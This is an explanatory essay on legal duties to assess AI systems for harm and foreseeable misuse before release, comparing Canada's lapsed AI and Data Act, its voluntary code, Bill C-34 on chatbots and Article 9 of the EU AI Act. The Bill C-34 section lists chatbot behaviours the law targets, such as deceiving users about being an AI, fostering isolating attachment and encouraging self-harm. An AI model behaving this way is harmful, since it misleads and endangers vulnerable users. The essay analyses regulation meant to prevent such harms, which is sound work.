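# Assessing the harms of high-impact AI systems before release, including reasonably foreseeable misuse

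## The duty to assess harm before release

A pre-release harm assessment is a search for ways an AI system could hurt people, carried out by the organisation that builds it before others start to use it. Canadian and European rule-makers have both written a duty of this kind for systems with serious consequences, such as tools that screen job applicants or help decide who gets credit. The *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (2023), a Government of Canada guide to a bill that Parliament never passed, contains one of the shortest statements of this duty. The government introduced the bill in June 2022 and released the guide the following March (Thompson, 2023, *Canadian government releases companion document to proposed AI law*).

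The guide sets out principles for high-impact systems, the Canadian term for AI systems whose use can seriously affect people's health, safety, rights or livelihood. The safety principle requires that such systems be "proactively assessed" for the harms their use could cause, including harms from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It also calls for measures to reduce the risk.

There are four requirements packed in here, and a developer can meet some of them while failing others.

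The word "proactively" is vague, but elsewhere in the guide the government says that measures to identify, assess and mitigate risks must be in place before anyone makes the system available for use. Making a system available covers selling it, providing access through a programming interface, and putting a working system online for the public. It does not cover a university researcher publishing a model, since a model alone is not yet a complete system.

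The duty to assess harm covers ordinary use, because a system can do harm even when everybody follows the instructions. The government's example is a large multinational's résumé-screening system that discriminated against women while shortlisting candidates, which was its intended use.

The duty also covers misuse that a reasonable developer could have foreseen. A developer who thoroughly identifies the dangers but releases the system unchanged has met the first sentence of the principle but violated the second.

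The principle does not specify who must do all this, but the government divides the work among businesses elsewhere in the guide. Those that design or develop a system are to identify and address its risks, and document its appropriate uses and limits. Those that make it available are to consider how people might use it and tell users about the restrictions. Those that run it are to keep to the indicated uses, assess and mitigate risk themselves, and monitor what happens.

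### The basic terms

The vocabulary is older than AI and easier to learn on a simpler product. Take a stepladder.

| Term | Meaning | With a stepladder |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever builds a system and releases it (EU law has "provider") | The ladder manufacturer |
| Deployer | Whoever uses a system in their own work | A painting firm that buys the ladder |
| Intended purpose | The use the developer has in mind, as shown by instructions, advertising and technical documents | Standing on the lower steps, with the legs locked open, to reach a wall |
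| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Use outside the intended purpose that predictable human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, may bring about | Standing on the top cap to reach the last corner of the ceiling |
| Hazard | A possible source of harm | The height above the floor |
| Harm | The damage itself | A broken wrist |
| Risk | The probability that a harm occurs, combined with its severity | How often painters fall, and how badly they land |

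Hazard and risk are different, though people often confuse them. The height of the ladder is the same hazard for a careful painter and a careless one, but the careless painter faces more risk. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international standards bodies for committees that draft safety standards, risk includes the probability of harm, which depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a dangerous event occurs, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the damage. A wider top step, a locking hinge and a handrail would each address a different one of these factors.

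In *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC determine a product's intended purpose from its labels, instructions, markings and sales material, not only from what the manufacturer later claims to have meant. For example, a manufacturer whose advertisement shows a man standing on the top cap of a stepladder will have trouble calling that misuse.

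The definition of harm changes more than any other when safety rules for products like ladders are adapted to AI. ISO/IEC limit harm to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. The Canadian government added psychological harm and economic loss to an individual. It treated "biased output" separately, defining it as unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that human rights law protects, including treatment that works through a stand-in variable. Without those additions, a hiring tool would hardly count as dangerous, because it can keep people out of work but cannot physically injure them.

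### Where the idea comes from

Product-safety specialists had worked out most of this duty decades before anyone applied it to AI. The first edition of ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990) already told committees to bear foreseeable misuse in mind. It described such misuse as "induced by the design of the product" in combination with common human behaviour. By 2014 the drafters had dropped the reference to design and kept "readily predictable human behaviour". The older wording supports the duty better because it implies that misuse is partly the manufacturer's doing, as when people step on the top of a ladder because it looks like a step.

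The 2014 drafters also said that designers should take known, predictable behaviour into account, even when customers don't use the product as they should. They were anticipating manufacturers' usual complaint about such customers.

Guide 51, as both editions are known, addresses people who write standards. EU machinery law binds manufacturers directly. Under the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), the manufacturer of a machine must:

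1. determine the machine's limits, which include its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse;
2. identify the hazards and the situations in which they threaten people;
3. estimate the risks from the severity and probability of injury;
4. evaluate whether those risks need reducing;
5. eliminate the hazards or reduce the risks, then go round again if necessary.

The manufacturer must consider misuse at the first step, before estimating any risks. The directive also requires a design that prevents abnormal use if such use would create a risk. NIST's *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive* paraphrases an earlier text, which had a milder reference to "uses that could reasonably be expected".

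The European Commission's guide to the directive takes its examples of foreseeable misuse from a machinery standard: an operator loses control of the machine, reacts by reflex when something jams, stops concentrating, takes the line of least resistance, or feels pressure to keep the machine running whatever happens. It mentions children separately. The Commission's own examples are ordinary. Someone operates a crane without putting out the stabilisers, a driver leaves the cab door of an earthmoving truck open on a hot day and so defeats the air filter, or two people work a press built for one. None of these people intends harm, and at least two of the causes, least resistance and pressure to keep going, are as common in an office as on a building site.

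Mitigation in this tradition starts with design, then moves to guards and protective devices, and relies on warnings last. For the crane, the Commission expects the manufacturer to try a device that stops it from operating until the stabilisers are in position, rather than going straight to a printed warning. ISO/IEC explain that protection built into a product tends to keep working, whereas guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may ignore instructions.

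ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard known as ISO 14971, applies to software that is itself a medical device. Its risk analysis covers misuse as well as intended use, and the 2019 edition added a formal definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse. According to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's online catalogue, that definition covers both lay and professional users, and includes deliberate misuse as well as mistakes. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, contrasts foreseeable misuse with "abnormal use", such as sabotage or gross negligence. Its example of abnormal use is a hospital technician who disables the alarms on a respirator to stop them going off. The example is awkward, because it seems easy to foresee that a tired technician would silence a noisy alarm.

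### What software changes

A system that produces text on request has too many possible uses, good and bad, to list, and its intended purpose may be as broad as "help people write". The Canadian government recognized this difficulty. It proposed that developers of general-purpose systems document and address the risks of bias and harmful content, because the people who use these systems have little influence over how they work.

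The number of users matters as much as the number of uses. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 100,000 will try something dangerous. A manufacturer with 10,000 ladders in circulation should expect a tenth of a case, so probably none. A developer with 10 million users should expect 100 cases. It is close to certain that some of those users will try it, even though nobody could predict which ones. For a mass product, "predictable" arguably has to refer to the behaviour of the whole group, and ISO/IEC come close to this meaning when they refer to the collective experience of the people who use the product.

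A system used at scale also reaches people who mean harm, whom the product-safety tradition mostly left out. CEN and CENELEC define reasonably foreseeable misuse as lawful use in good faith, even when intentional, and say manufacturers generally need not plan for knowing abuse outside special areas such as security. That rule is sensible for a ladder but poorly suited to a system that imitates voices, because fraud is among its most obvious misuses.

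The European Union's 2006 machinery directive required control systems to withstand operating stresses and "external influences". *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the directive on January 20, 2027, also requires them to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation.

The same regulation covers machines whose behaviour changes after sale. Manufacturers must assess the hazards of any "self-evolving behaviour" that they intend and can foresee at the time of sale. But an AI system can also behave differently because its developer updates it or because users discover a technique nobody had tried, so a single assessment before release becomes outdated. Recital 65 of the EU's AI Act therefore describes risk management as a continuous process that begins with the pre-release assessment and lasts for the system's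 whole life.

### How it differs from liability and from a ban

Lawmakers can also deal with dangerous products after the damage has happened, by letting injured people sue or by punishing the seller. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, and it spares the state from supervising products that turn out to be harmless. But liability only works if somebody notices the harm. The Government of Canada pointed out that human rights commissions already offer redress for discrimination, but that people harmed by a biased AI system may never learn of it. A rejected job applicant cannot see how the system ranked the other applicants, so she has no evidence to bring to a commission.

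The Canadian bill also contained criminal offences, separate from the duty to assess. A person would commit one of them by making a system available while knowing it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless as to whether it was, if its use then caused such harm. A developer would breach the duty to assess by releasing a high-impact system without assessing it, without any need to prove knowledge, recklessness or harm. Conversely, a business that ran a system and met its own obligations would not be liable under the Act merely because harm occurred.

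According to *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), the draft EU law prohibited systems whose risks the drafters thought unacceptable and imposed requirements on high-risk ones. On Schuett's reading, the drafters expected some risk to remain despite those requirements, and the risk-management article is meant to make developers find that risk and reduce it to an acceptable level. A ban suits a use that is bad almost everywhere, but most consequential systems don't fit that description. A screening tool, for example, may be tolerable with one design and indefensible with another. The drawback of regulating a system instead of banning it is that the developer, who wants to sell it, makes the first judgment about whether it is safe enough.

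### The case for the duty, and the main worry

The duty falls on the developer because it can act earliest and, usually, at the lowest cost. It can change the training data, remove a feature or restrict access before any customer depends on the product. A deployer is mostly limited to weaker measures, such as writing a policy and training its staff, which rank lowest in the product-safety order.

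This argument is slightly weaker for software because a developer, unlike a crane manufacturer, can often repair every copy overnight. Fixing problems after release works for a crash or a garbled menu, but an update does not restore a job that someone has already lost. A stronger objection is that the developer never sees the workplace, while the deployer knows which staff are overworked and which instructions they skip. The Canadian scheme therefore gave duties to both.

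The main worry about the duty is that nobody can list every misuse. The European Commission accepts that machinery manufacturers cannot be expected to consider all possible misuse, only what they can predict from past use of the same or similar machines, accident investigations and knowledge of human behaviour. Manufacturers of industrial presses have generations of accidents to study. The developer of a new kind of AI system may have only a few months of testing and some reports about a rival's product, so the duty is hardest to carry out for the newest kinds of system.

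A developer may treat a finished list of misuses as proof of safety and stop looking. A regulator who knows what harm occurred may decide that the developer should have foreseen everything. The word "reasonably" is supposed to guard against the second error, but it does so only if people judge the search by what the developer could have known at the time. ISO/IEC wrote in 1990 that "There can be no absolute safety". Nobody could meet a duty to list every misuse, but a developer can search competently and act on the results, and an outsider can check whether it has done so.

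## How Canada has written the duty

Canada has no general law in force that requires private developers to assess AI systems for harm before release. An earlier bill died without becoming law, and a newer one on social media and chatbots is still before Parliament. Canada also has a voluntary code and a policy for federal departments.

| Text | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Wording on misuse | When | Sanction |
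|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, with the 2023 amendments (lapsed) | Businesses that release or run a system | An intended use in one of seven classes, or a general-purpose design | Any other "reasonably foreseeable" use | Before first release and after major changes | Orders, penalties, prosecution |
| Voluntary code (2023) | Signatories | An advanced generative system with general-purpose abilities | "Inappropriate or malicious use" | Before deployment | None |
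| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (in force) | Federal departments | Automating all or part of an administrative decision | None of its own | Before the system goes into production | Internal to government |
| Bill C-34 (2026, not yet law) | Operators of large or designated chatbot services | User numbers, or designation by cabinet | None; it lists harmful content and behaviour | No assessment before launch | Penalties and fines tied to global revenue |

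### A bill about foreseeable "use"

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was the third part of Bill C-27, which the government tabled in 2022. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the central duty in that version required the person responsible for an AI system to decide whether it was high-impact and, if so, to put measures in place to find, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output from its use. The government intended to define "high-impact" later, in regulations.

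That duty mentioned neither misuse nor foreseeability. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" came from the government's 2023 guide, which could not bind anyone.

On April 24, 2023, MPs passed the bill at second reading, the vote on its general principle, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*. Businesses and MPs kept asking for more clarity. In November, the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee studying the bill a full set of amendments, with a guide from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, explaining them.

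The amendments added a schedule of seven classes of use:

1. decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal;
2. decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and in what order of priority;
3. biometric identification without consent, and the use of biometric data to judge behaviour or state of mind;
4. the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms;
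5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which have their own rules;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them;
7. police work.

A system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded" to fall within a class. A developer could not avoid this test by leaving hiring out of its marketing if everything else about the product showed that it was meant for hiring.

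Clause 10 required an assessment of such a system's possible adverse impacts before its first release. The assessment had to cover both the intended use and "any other use of the system that is reasonably foreseeable". The person releasing the system also had to establish measures against the resulting risks, test whether those measures worked, and prepare an operating manual.

The bill never mentioned foreseeable misuse, even as amended. This makes little practical difference, because misuse is one kind of "other use", and the amended wording is in some ways better. A developer told to look for misuse may think of abuse and carelessness but overlook an employer who openly uses a hiring tool to decide whom to lay off. The drafters also left out the limit to lawful use in good faith that the European standards bodies apply to ordinary products, so the clause would have covered foreseeable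 fraud too.

However, the duty had a gap, because foreseeable uses mattered only once a system was classed as high-impact, and that classification depended only on intended uses. If a company sold software for summarising long documents and recruiters predictably started using it to compare résumés, clause 10 would not apply, because the hiring use was foreseeable but not intended. The government's earlier guide had taken a wider view, listing "potential unintended consequences" among the factors for deciding which systems were high-impact.

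A separate clause on general-purpose systems closed part of this gap. It covered systems designed for use in many fields, including fields nobody contemplated during development, and required an assessment of any reasonably foreseeable use, whether or not the developer intended it. It also required a qualified third party to check compliance before release. The amendments did not require this check for a system that was only high-impact, such as a dedicated hiring tool. This seems backwards if the aim was to protect people from consequential decisions.

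Some updates made a system legally new, so the developer had to assess it again. For high-impact systems, these were updates that moved the intended use into another class, changed the risks of the intended use, or could make existing safeguards less effective. An update that made a new kind of misuse possible without weakening any safeguard would not have required a new assessment. The drafters avoided this problem for general-purpose systems by requiring a new assessment when an update changed the risks from any use.

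The amendments also made the deployer's duties more specific. An employer running a hiring tool would have had to test its own safeguards and have people oversee the tool. If the employer had reasonable grounds to believe that the developer had skipped the pre-release assessment, it would have had to make sure the assessment was done. If it found that the tool had caused serious harm, or that the safeguards against such harm were not working, it would have had to report to a new AI and Data Commissioner and stop using the tool until it had fixed the problem. The department meant this to include near misses, where only luck or outside help had prevented the harm.

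The Commissioner could order a business suspected of a breach to pay for an independent audit, and the minister could order it to withdraw a system it could not bring into compliance. The bill also allowed administrative penalties, though these needed further regulations, and prosecution in serious cases, where a firm could defend itself by showing due care. The Government of Canada planned to start with education and voluntary compliance, and expected the Act to come into force at least two years after royal assent.

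The bill died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management*, an entry in an online policy timeline.

### The voluntary code

While the bill was in committee, the government offered companies a voluntary code to sign. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) announced the code on September 27, 2023, with immediate effect. It covers advanced generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content.

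Signatories to the code (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023) commit to a comprehensive assessment of "reasonably foreseeable potential adverse impacts", including risks from "inappropriate or malicious use". They must also have the necessary mitigations in place before deployment.

The list of signatories has grown from 14 in the autumn of 2023 to 46, including Cohere, IBM and Workday, which sells human-resources software. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* gives ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as good examples of systems that the code should cover. None of their developers (OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta) is on the list.

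The same page excludes generative tools with a specific, low-risk function, such as grammar correction. A hiring tool is not low-risk, so this exclusion doesn't cover it, but it also falls outside the main scope because it is not general-purpose. The department suggests only that organisations could adapt many of the measures to high-impact systems.

The code divides the work between developers and "managers", which most other texts call deployers. Managing includes putting a system into operation, controlling access to it and monitoring it, according to an early copy of the code that includes its footnotes (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management*, 2023).

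| Commitment | Developers | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Assess foreseeable harm, including from inappropriate or malicious use | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigate the risks, for example with safeguards against malicious use | Yes | No |
| Give other businesses guidance on appropriate use | Yes | No |
| Test for biased output before release | Yes | No |
| Carry out red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system cause harm) | Yes | No |
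| Obtain third-party audits before release | Only for systems available to the public | No |
| Monitor for harmful uses after release | No | Yes |
| Keep a database of reported incidents and provide updates | Yes | No |

Developers and managers both have to look for misuse, but only developers commit to safeguards against it before release. A manager that expects its own staff to misuse a system has promised to watch for the problem, then tell the developer or add usage controls as needed. In the department's example, a manager notices that a system is giving inaccurate health advice, adjusts its own measures if it can, and otherwise reports the incident to the developer, who tracks it and updates the system. This is a reasonable way to handle surprises, but a poor way to handle a problem the manager had already predicted in its assessment.

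The Government of Canada's stricter August 2023 draft, *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI*, treated malicious use and "harmful inappropriate use" separately. Its examples of malicious use were impersonating real people and "spearfishing", or sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular victim. Its example of inappropriate use was relying on a language model for medical or legal advice. Developers and deployers were to take steps to prevent malicious use. Operators shared the duty to prevent inappropriate use, and the draft suggested making the system's capabilities and limits clear to users.

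After a consultation with 92 respondents, the department merged the two duties and dropped the examples. It added the words "reasonably foreseeable" and replaced prevention with "proportionate measures" to mitigate risk. It also narrowed the commitment on audits. The draft had called on everyone involved for internal and external audits before and after a system went into operation, whereas the final code asks only developers of publicly available systems for third-party audits before release.

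Some of this was realistic, since no developer can promise that its system will never be used to impersonate anyone. But losing the examples was a mistake. They showed signatories that malicious and trusting users can both cause harm, and that the remedies differ. A clear statement of the system's limits may help someone seeking legal advice, but it will not stop a fraudster.

The department wrote the code as an interim measure pending regulations under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The early version described measures to apply "in advance of binding regulation", a phrase the department has since removed. The code does not change signatories' existing legal obligations, and it has no penalty for breaking a commitment.

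### The government's own systems

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making is already in force, but only for the federal government. It is a policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the public service. It covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. When critics asked why Bill C-27 left out government bodies, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada pointed to this directive and to the stricter human rights obligations those bodies have.

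Before a department puts such a system into production, it must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which is a questionnaire with a score. Some answers add risk points, based for example on how vulnerable the affected people are, what data the system uses, and how long the effects of a decision last. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, is the raw impact score. Other answers add mitigation points, for steps such as consulting experts or testing the data for bias. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score.

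The result places the system in one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the scale. A project with a raw score of 55% would be at Level III with weak mitigation and at Level II with strong mitigation. At Level III and above, a human must make the final decision.

The questions cover the project as the department has planned it. They do not require a list of foreseeable misuses, so a department could finish the questionnaire without considering whether hurried officials will simply accept every recommendation. Fixed questions make projects easy to compare and awkward subjects hard to skip, but they are unlikely to reveal a problem that the questionnaire's designers had not thought of. A department that ignores the directive faces internal measures rather than a fine.

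### Chatbots and Bill C-34

By 2026 the Government of Canada no longer considered voluntary measures sufficient, at least for online services. *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, its summary of the bill it introduced on June 10, 2026, states that voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) binds whoever operates a chatbot service, which may not be the company that developed the model. A chatbot service is a publicly accessible AI system that converses in a human-like way and could simulate a lasting relationship with a user, such as friendship or therapy. A tool that ranks job applicants for employers would almost certainly fall outside this definition. The duties apply once a service has a certain number of users, which cabinet will set by regulation. Cabinet may also designate a smaller service that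 poses a significant risk of harm.

Operators must take adequate measures against the risk that the chatbot will communicate any of seven types of harmful content:

- intimate images or video shared without the person's consent, including realistic fakes;
- material that sexually victimizes children or harms survivors again;
- material that could lead a child to self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder;
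- bullying of children;
- material likely to stir up hatred on a ground that human rights law protects;
- incitement to violence;
- terrorist or violent extremist material.

They must do the same for four types of harmful behaviour: deceiving users about being an AI system, giving advice while posing as a licensed professional, using manipulative techniques to foster an attachment that may isolate the user, and encouraging self-harm, suicide or serious violence.

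The duty for emergencies is stricter. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to seriously injure or kill someone, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets them talk to a human. The law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) attributes this provision to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill does not oblige operators to call the police, but the new Digital Safety Commission would have to issue guidelines on when they should.

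The chatbot provisions do not require an assessment before launch. Since a new service normally has few users, it may have been public for months before the duties apply. The operator must then submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish it. The plan must contain the operator's own assessment of the listed risks, the measures it has taken, how well they work and how it measured their effectiveness. The operator must also report what users flagged, how many times it notified the police, and what resources it devotes to compliance. It can omit trade secrets and confidential technical information from the public version.

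Publication lets outsiders compare an operator's account with what they see on the service, and the Commission could give accredited researchers access to the underlying data. But DLA Piper warns that plaintiffs could use a published plan to build class actions if the disclosed measures prove inadequate. Operators worried about lawsuits may therefore disclose as little as they can.

The Commission could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of the operator's gross global revenue, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. For the most serious offences, a court could fine an operator up to $20 million or 5% of that revenue, but it could not send anyone to prison.

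In both cases the operator has a due diligence defence, so it avoids liability if it shows that it took reasonable care to prevent the breach. This may make foreseeability relevant again, even though the bill does not mention it, because it is hard for the operator to show that it took care without showing what it expected to go wrong.

The bill is now before the House of Commons heritage committee. On December 1, 2026, the responsible minister, Marc Miller, told reporters he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*, The Canadian Press). As of December 5, one day of public testimony remained, with amendments to follow in the new year, according to a post on a Canadian media-policy blog (howardalaw, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

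### A closed list or an open duty

Bill C-27 would have made developers search for harms that nobody had written down. Bill C-34 gives operators the list.

An advantage of a list is that an operator knows which risks it must deal with, and the Commission can check whether it has done so without arguing about what anyone should have predicted. The duty also doesn't depend on the user's intentions. If a teenager tricks a chatbot into encouraging self-harm, the operator must deal with that risk just as if the chatbot had done it unprompted.

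Conservative MPs questioned Miller at committee about whether the bill could lead to censorship. They would have had a stronger case against a duty to prevent any foreseeable harm from text, because an operator under such a duty would be tempted to block anything doubtful. The bill expressly states that social media operators do not have to limit expression unreasonably. The chatbot provisions contain no such clause, so much of the protection for expression there comes from the closed list.

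The weakness of a list is that it can leave out misuses the government has already foreseen. The list in Bill C-34 omits targeted phishing. It covers impersonating a real person to deceive a third party only where this involves fake intimate images, and medical and legal advice only where the chatbot poses as a licensed professional. The government had given all three misuses as examples in August 2023, three years earlier, when it was writing about much the same kind of system.

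Regulations could add new types of harmful behaviour, but Parliament would have to amend the definition of harmful content to add new types of content. The bill does require operators to summarise in their safety plans any research they have done on unlisted content, behaviour or design features that pose a risk of significant psychological or physical harm. This is the closest the bill comes to an open-ended duty, but it has the perverse effect that operators can avoid reporting on new dangers by not studying them.

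I think a closed list makes sense for deciding which harms an operator can be fined for failing to mitigate, especially where speech is involved, but much less sense for deciding which harms it must look for, because the search is meant to find what legislators missed. Parliament could keep the list and still require a broader search before launch.

Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary has proposed a more modest change, according to howardalaw. She advised the committee to state in the bill that safety plans must address addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation and interactive safeguards. That would direct attention to the features that cause harm as well as harmful content, though her list seems to fit social media better than chatbots.

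### How much to leave to regulations

Lawyers most often complain that the bill leaves too much unsettled. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), another law firm's bulletin, counts more than 30 powers to make regulations. The undecided matters include the number of users that brings a service within the law, the design features that operators must build in, and how often they must report. The meaning of "adequate" is also less certain for chatbots than for social media, because the bill tells the Commission to weigh factors such as the effectiveness of the measures and the size of the service for social media, but gives no factors for chatbots.

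Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, also criticizes the bill for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations. He reports that one MP defended this in the House by claiming that a bill addressing all of them would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist finds implausible. He quotes Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, who said that by the government's estimates the new regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to be appointed and start making rules.

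The government has some grounds for leaving details to regulations, because chatbots change faster than Parliament can amend statutes, and a threshold or technical measure fixed in 2026 might be outdated by 2028. But whether a company is covered at all is too basic to leave to regulations. The government faced the same complaint about Bill C-27, which originally left the meaning of "high-impact" to regulations. It responded by writing the seven classes into the bill, in a schedule of about a page, and letting cabinet change them later.

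## How EU law writes the duty

Unlike Canada, the European Union has a general AI law. The AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to look for harms before release and reduce them. The central provision is Article 9, which developers do not have to comply with until December 2027 at the earliest.

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product that needs outside approval under EU safety law, or a safety component of one, as with some medical devices. Or its developer may intend it for one of the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or marking exams. Because the annex goes by intended use, a merely foreseeable use does not make a tool high-risk, and clause 10 of the Canadian bill has the same gap. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

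### Article 9, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the provision as it stood on July 27, 2026, begins by requiring every high-risk system to have a risk management system, which is a set of procedures rather than software. On Schuett's reading, a developer has implemented these procedures only when the employees concerned understand what they have to do and do it.

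The procedures must run for the system's whole life and include four steps:

- Point (a): identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose.
- Point (b): estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3(13) defines.
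- Point (c): evaluate any other risks that come to light in the data the developer collects after release.
- Point (d): adopt measures designed to address the risks identified under point (a).

The Act does not define these terms. Schuett takes most of his definitions from Guide 51, so estimating and evaluating a risk mean much the same as in machinery law. He would count a risk as "known" if the developer could have discovered it with reasonable effort, for instance because a public database of AI incidents lists it. For risks that have not yet materialised, he suggests that the effort required of a developer should grow with the potential damage, so hardly any developer could claim that a catastrophe was unforeseeable.

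He also thinks that point (c) extends the duty to misuse that nobody could have foreseen, once the data show that it is happening.

The steps are repeated, as they are for machinery. Schuett considers two rounds the minimum, one during development and one before release. He concludes that the developer must stop if no measure reduces the risk enough, although this is not explicit in Article 9.

Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the developer can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. For example, a developer probably cannot prevent an employer who has already decided to promote a friend from using a computer score to justify the choice. But the limit excludes fewer risks than it seems to, because a developer can warn against almost any misuse, and a warning is a form of information. Developers also still have to look for risks,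 because they cannot tell whether a risk is reducible before finding it.

Paragraph 5 ranks measures in the usual product-safety order: design, as far as technically feasible, then controls where appropriate, then information and perhaps training for deployers. Schuett gives the example of a language model that produces abusive text. The developer could retrain the model, then filter its output, then inform users. When choosing measures, the developer must consider what deployers are likely to know and the setting in which they will probably work. Under paragraph 4, it must also consider how the Act's requirements affect one another. For example, detailed logs help a supervisor find errors but also store more information about the people concerned.

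After these measures, the remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall. The overall test matters because risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. Article 9 sets no numerical threshold for either test.

Under paragraphs 6 to 8, developers must test the system before release and, as appropriate, during development. Testing may include trials in real-world conditions. Developers must set their metrics and thresholds in advance, so that they cannot measure an error rate first and then declare it good enough.

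Article 9 does not expressly require developers to test what happens when people misuse a system, but the better reading is that they must. The tests have to help identify the right measures, and a developer cannot sensibly choose a measure against misuse without trying the misuse out. A developer could still argue that it has tested enough once the system works as advertised, because the test thresholds must suit the system's intended purpose and the tests must show that it performs consistently for that purpose.

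The clause on children and other vulnerable groups has a similar weakness. It requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm them "in view of its intended purpose", so it gives little help where teenagers predictably use a system meant for adults.

### Warnings and human oversight

Two further articles mention misuse. One of them, the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the instructions for use to describe any known or foreseeable circumstance in which intended use or foreseeable misuse may lead to risks. The instructions must also cover accuracy, limitations and human oversight, and be understandable to deployers. Mondaq's *AESIA's specialised technical guides to support compliance* summarises guides from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. According to this summary, the transparency guide advises developers to identify foreseeable misuses, warn of them, and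 supply metrics that let users notice failures in real time.

These warnings go to deployers, and Article 13 gives job applicants and patients no right to see them. People can also learn how to misuse the system from a frank warning. If the instructions explain that hidden text in a résumé raises its score, an applicant will eventually find out.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, especially risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The developer either builds the oversight measures into the system or identifies ones for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, override that output and stop the system.

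Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output. This is perhaps the easiest misuse to foresee in a tool that gives recommendations. A deployer buys the tool to save time, the instructions tell its staff to judge every case independently, and after a few weeks the staff approve whatever it recommends. Awareness is a weak remedy, because a tired official can know about automation bias and still click "accept". A developer that takes Article 14 seriously would do more, for example by requiring officials to give a written reason for their own judgment before they can see the recommendation.

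### Must developers act on foreseeable misuse?

Point (d) of Article 9 requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which covers only intended use. Foreseeable misuse appears in point (b), which point (d) does not mention. Read literally, the article requires a developer to assess how likely and how harmful a foreseeable misuse is, but not to take measures against it.

AESIA's (2025) guide to Article 9 uses a system that recommends employees for promotion as its example throughout. The developer of such a system might tell employers not to run it on anyone who has recently been on long leave, because it would have too little performance data. Busy personnel departments would predictably run it on everybody, and people returning from parental leave would get low scores. The developer could make the software refuse to score incomplete records. On the narrow reading, Article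 9 requires the developer to estimate the harm but not to build in the refusal.

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not have this problem. As Schuett describes it, point (a) covered the known and foreseeable risks "associated with each high-risk AI system", without restricting them to intended use. The residual-risk clause expressly required the remaining risk to be acceptable under both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

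In 2022 the French government, then chairing the Council, where member states negotiate EU laws, proposed tying point (a) to the intended purpose, deleting point (b), removing misuse from the residual-risk clause, and adding what is now paragraph 3. The Czech government kept these changes when it became chair. The final Act follows the Council's approach in point (a) and the residual-risk clause, but restores point (b). Negotiators may have kept point (b) without adjusting the provisions around it, though the wording alone can't prove this.

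A defender of the narrow reading would reply that the changes were deliberate. The legislators had a draft that clearly covered misuse and chose a weaker one. Schuett himself observed that the Council's proposals would reduce the types of risk for which developers are responsible. The legislators could also have corrected any mistake in July 2026, when they amended Articles 6 and 10, but they left Article 9 unchanged.

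These arguments are reasonable, but most of the surrounding text supports the broader reading. Paragraph 5 requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", a phrase that refers to the whole of that paragraph. Developers evaluate misuse under point (b), so a misuse risk evaluated there seems to be included. The narrow reading is still possible if the phrase means only risks that have gone through both point (a) and point (b). But then the reference to misuse in point (b) would have almost no effect, because developers would decide whether a risk was acceptable, with no consequence if it was not.

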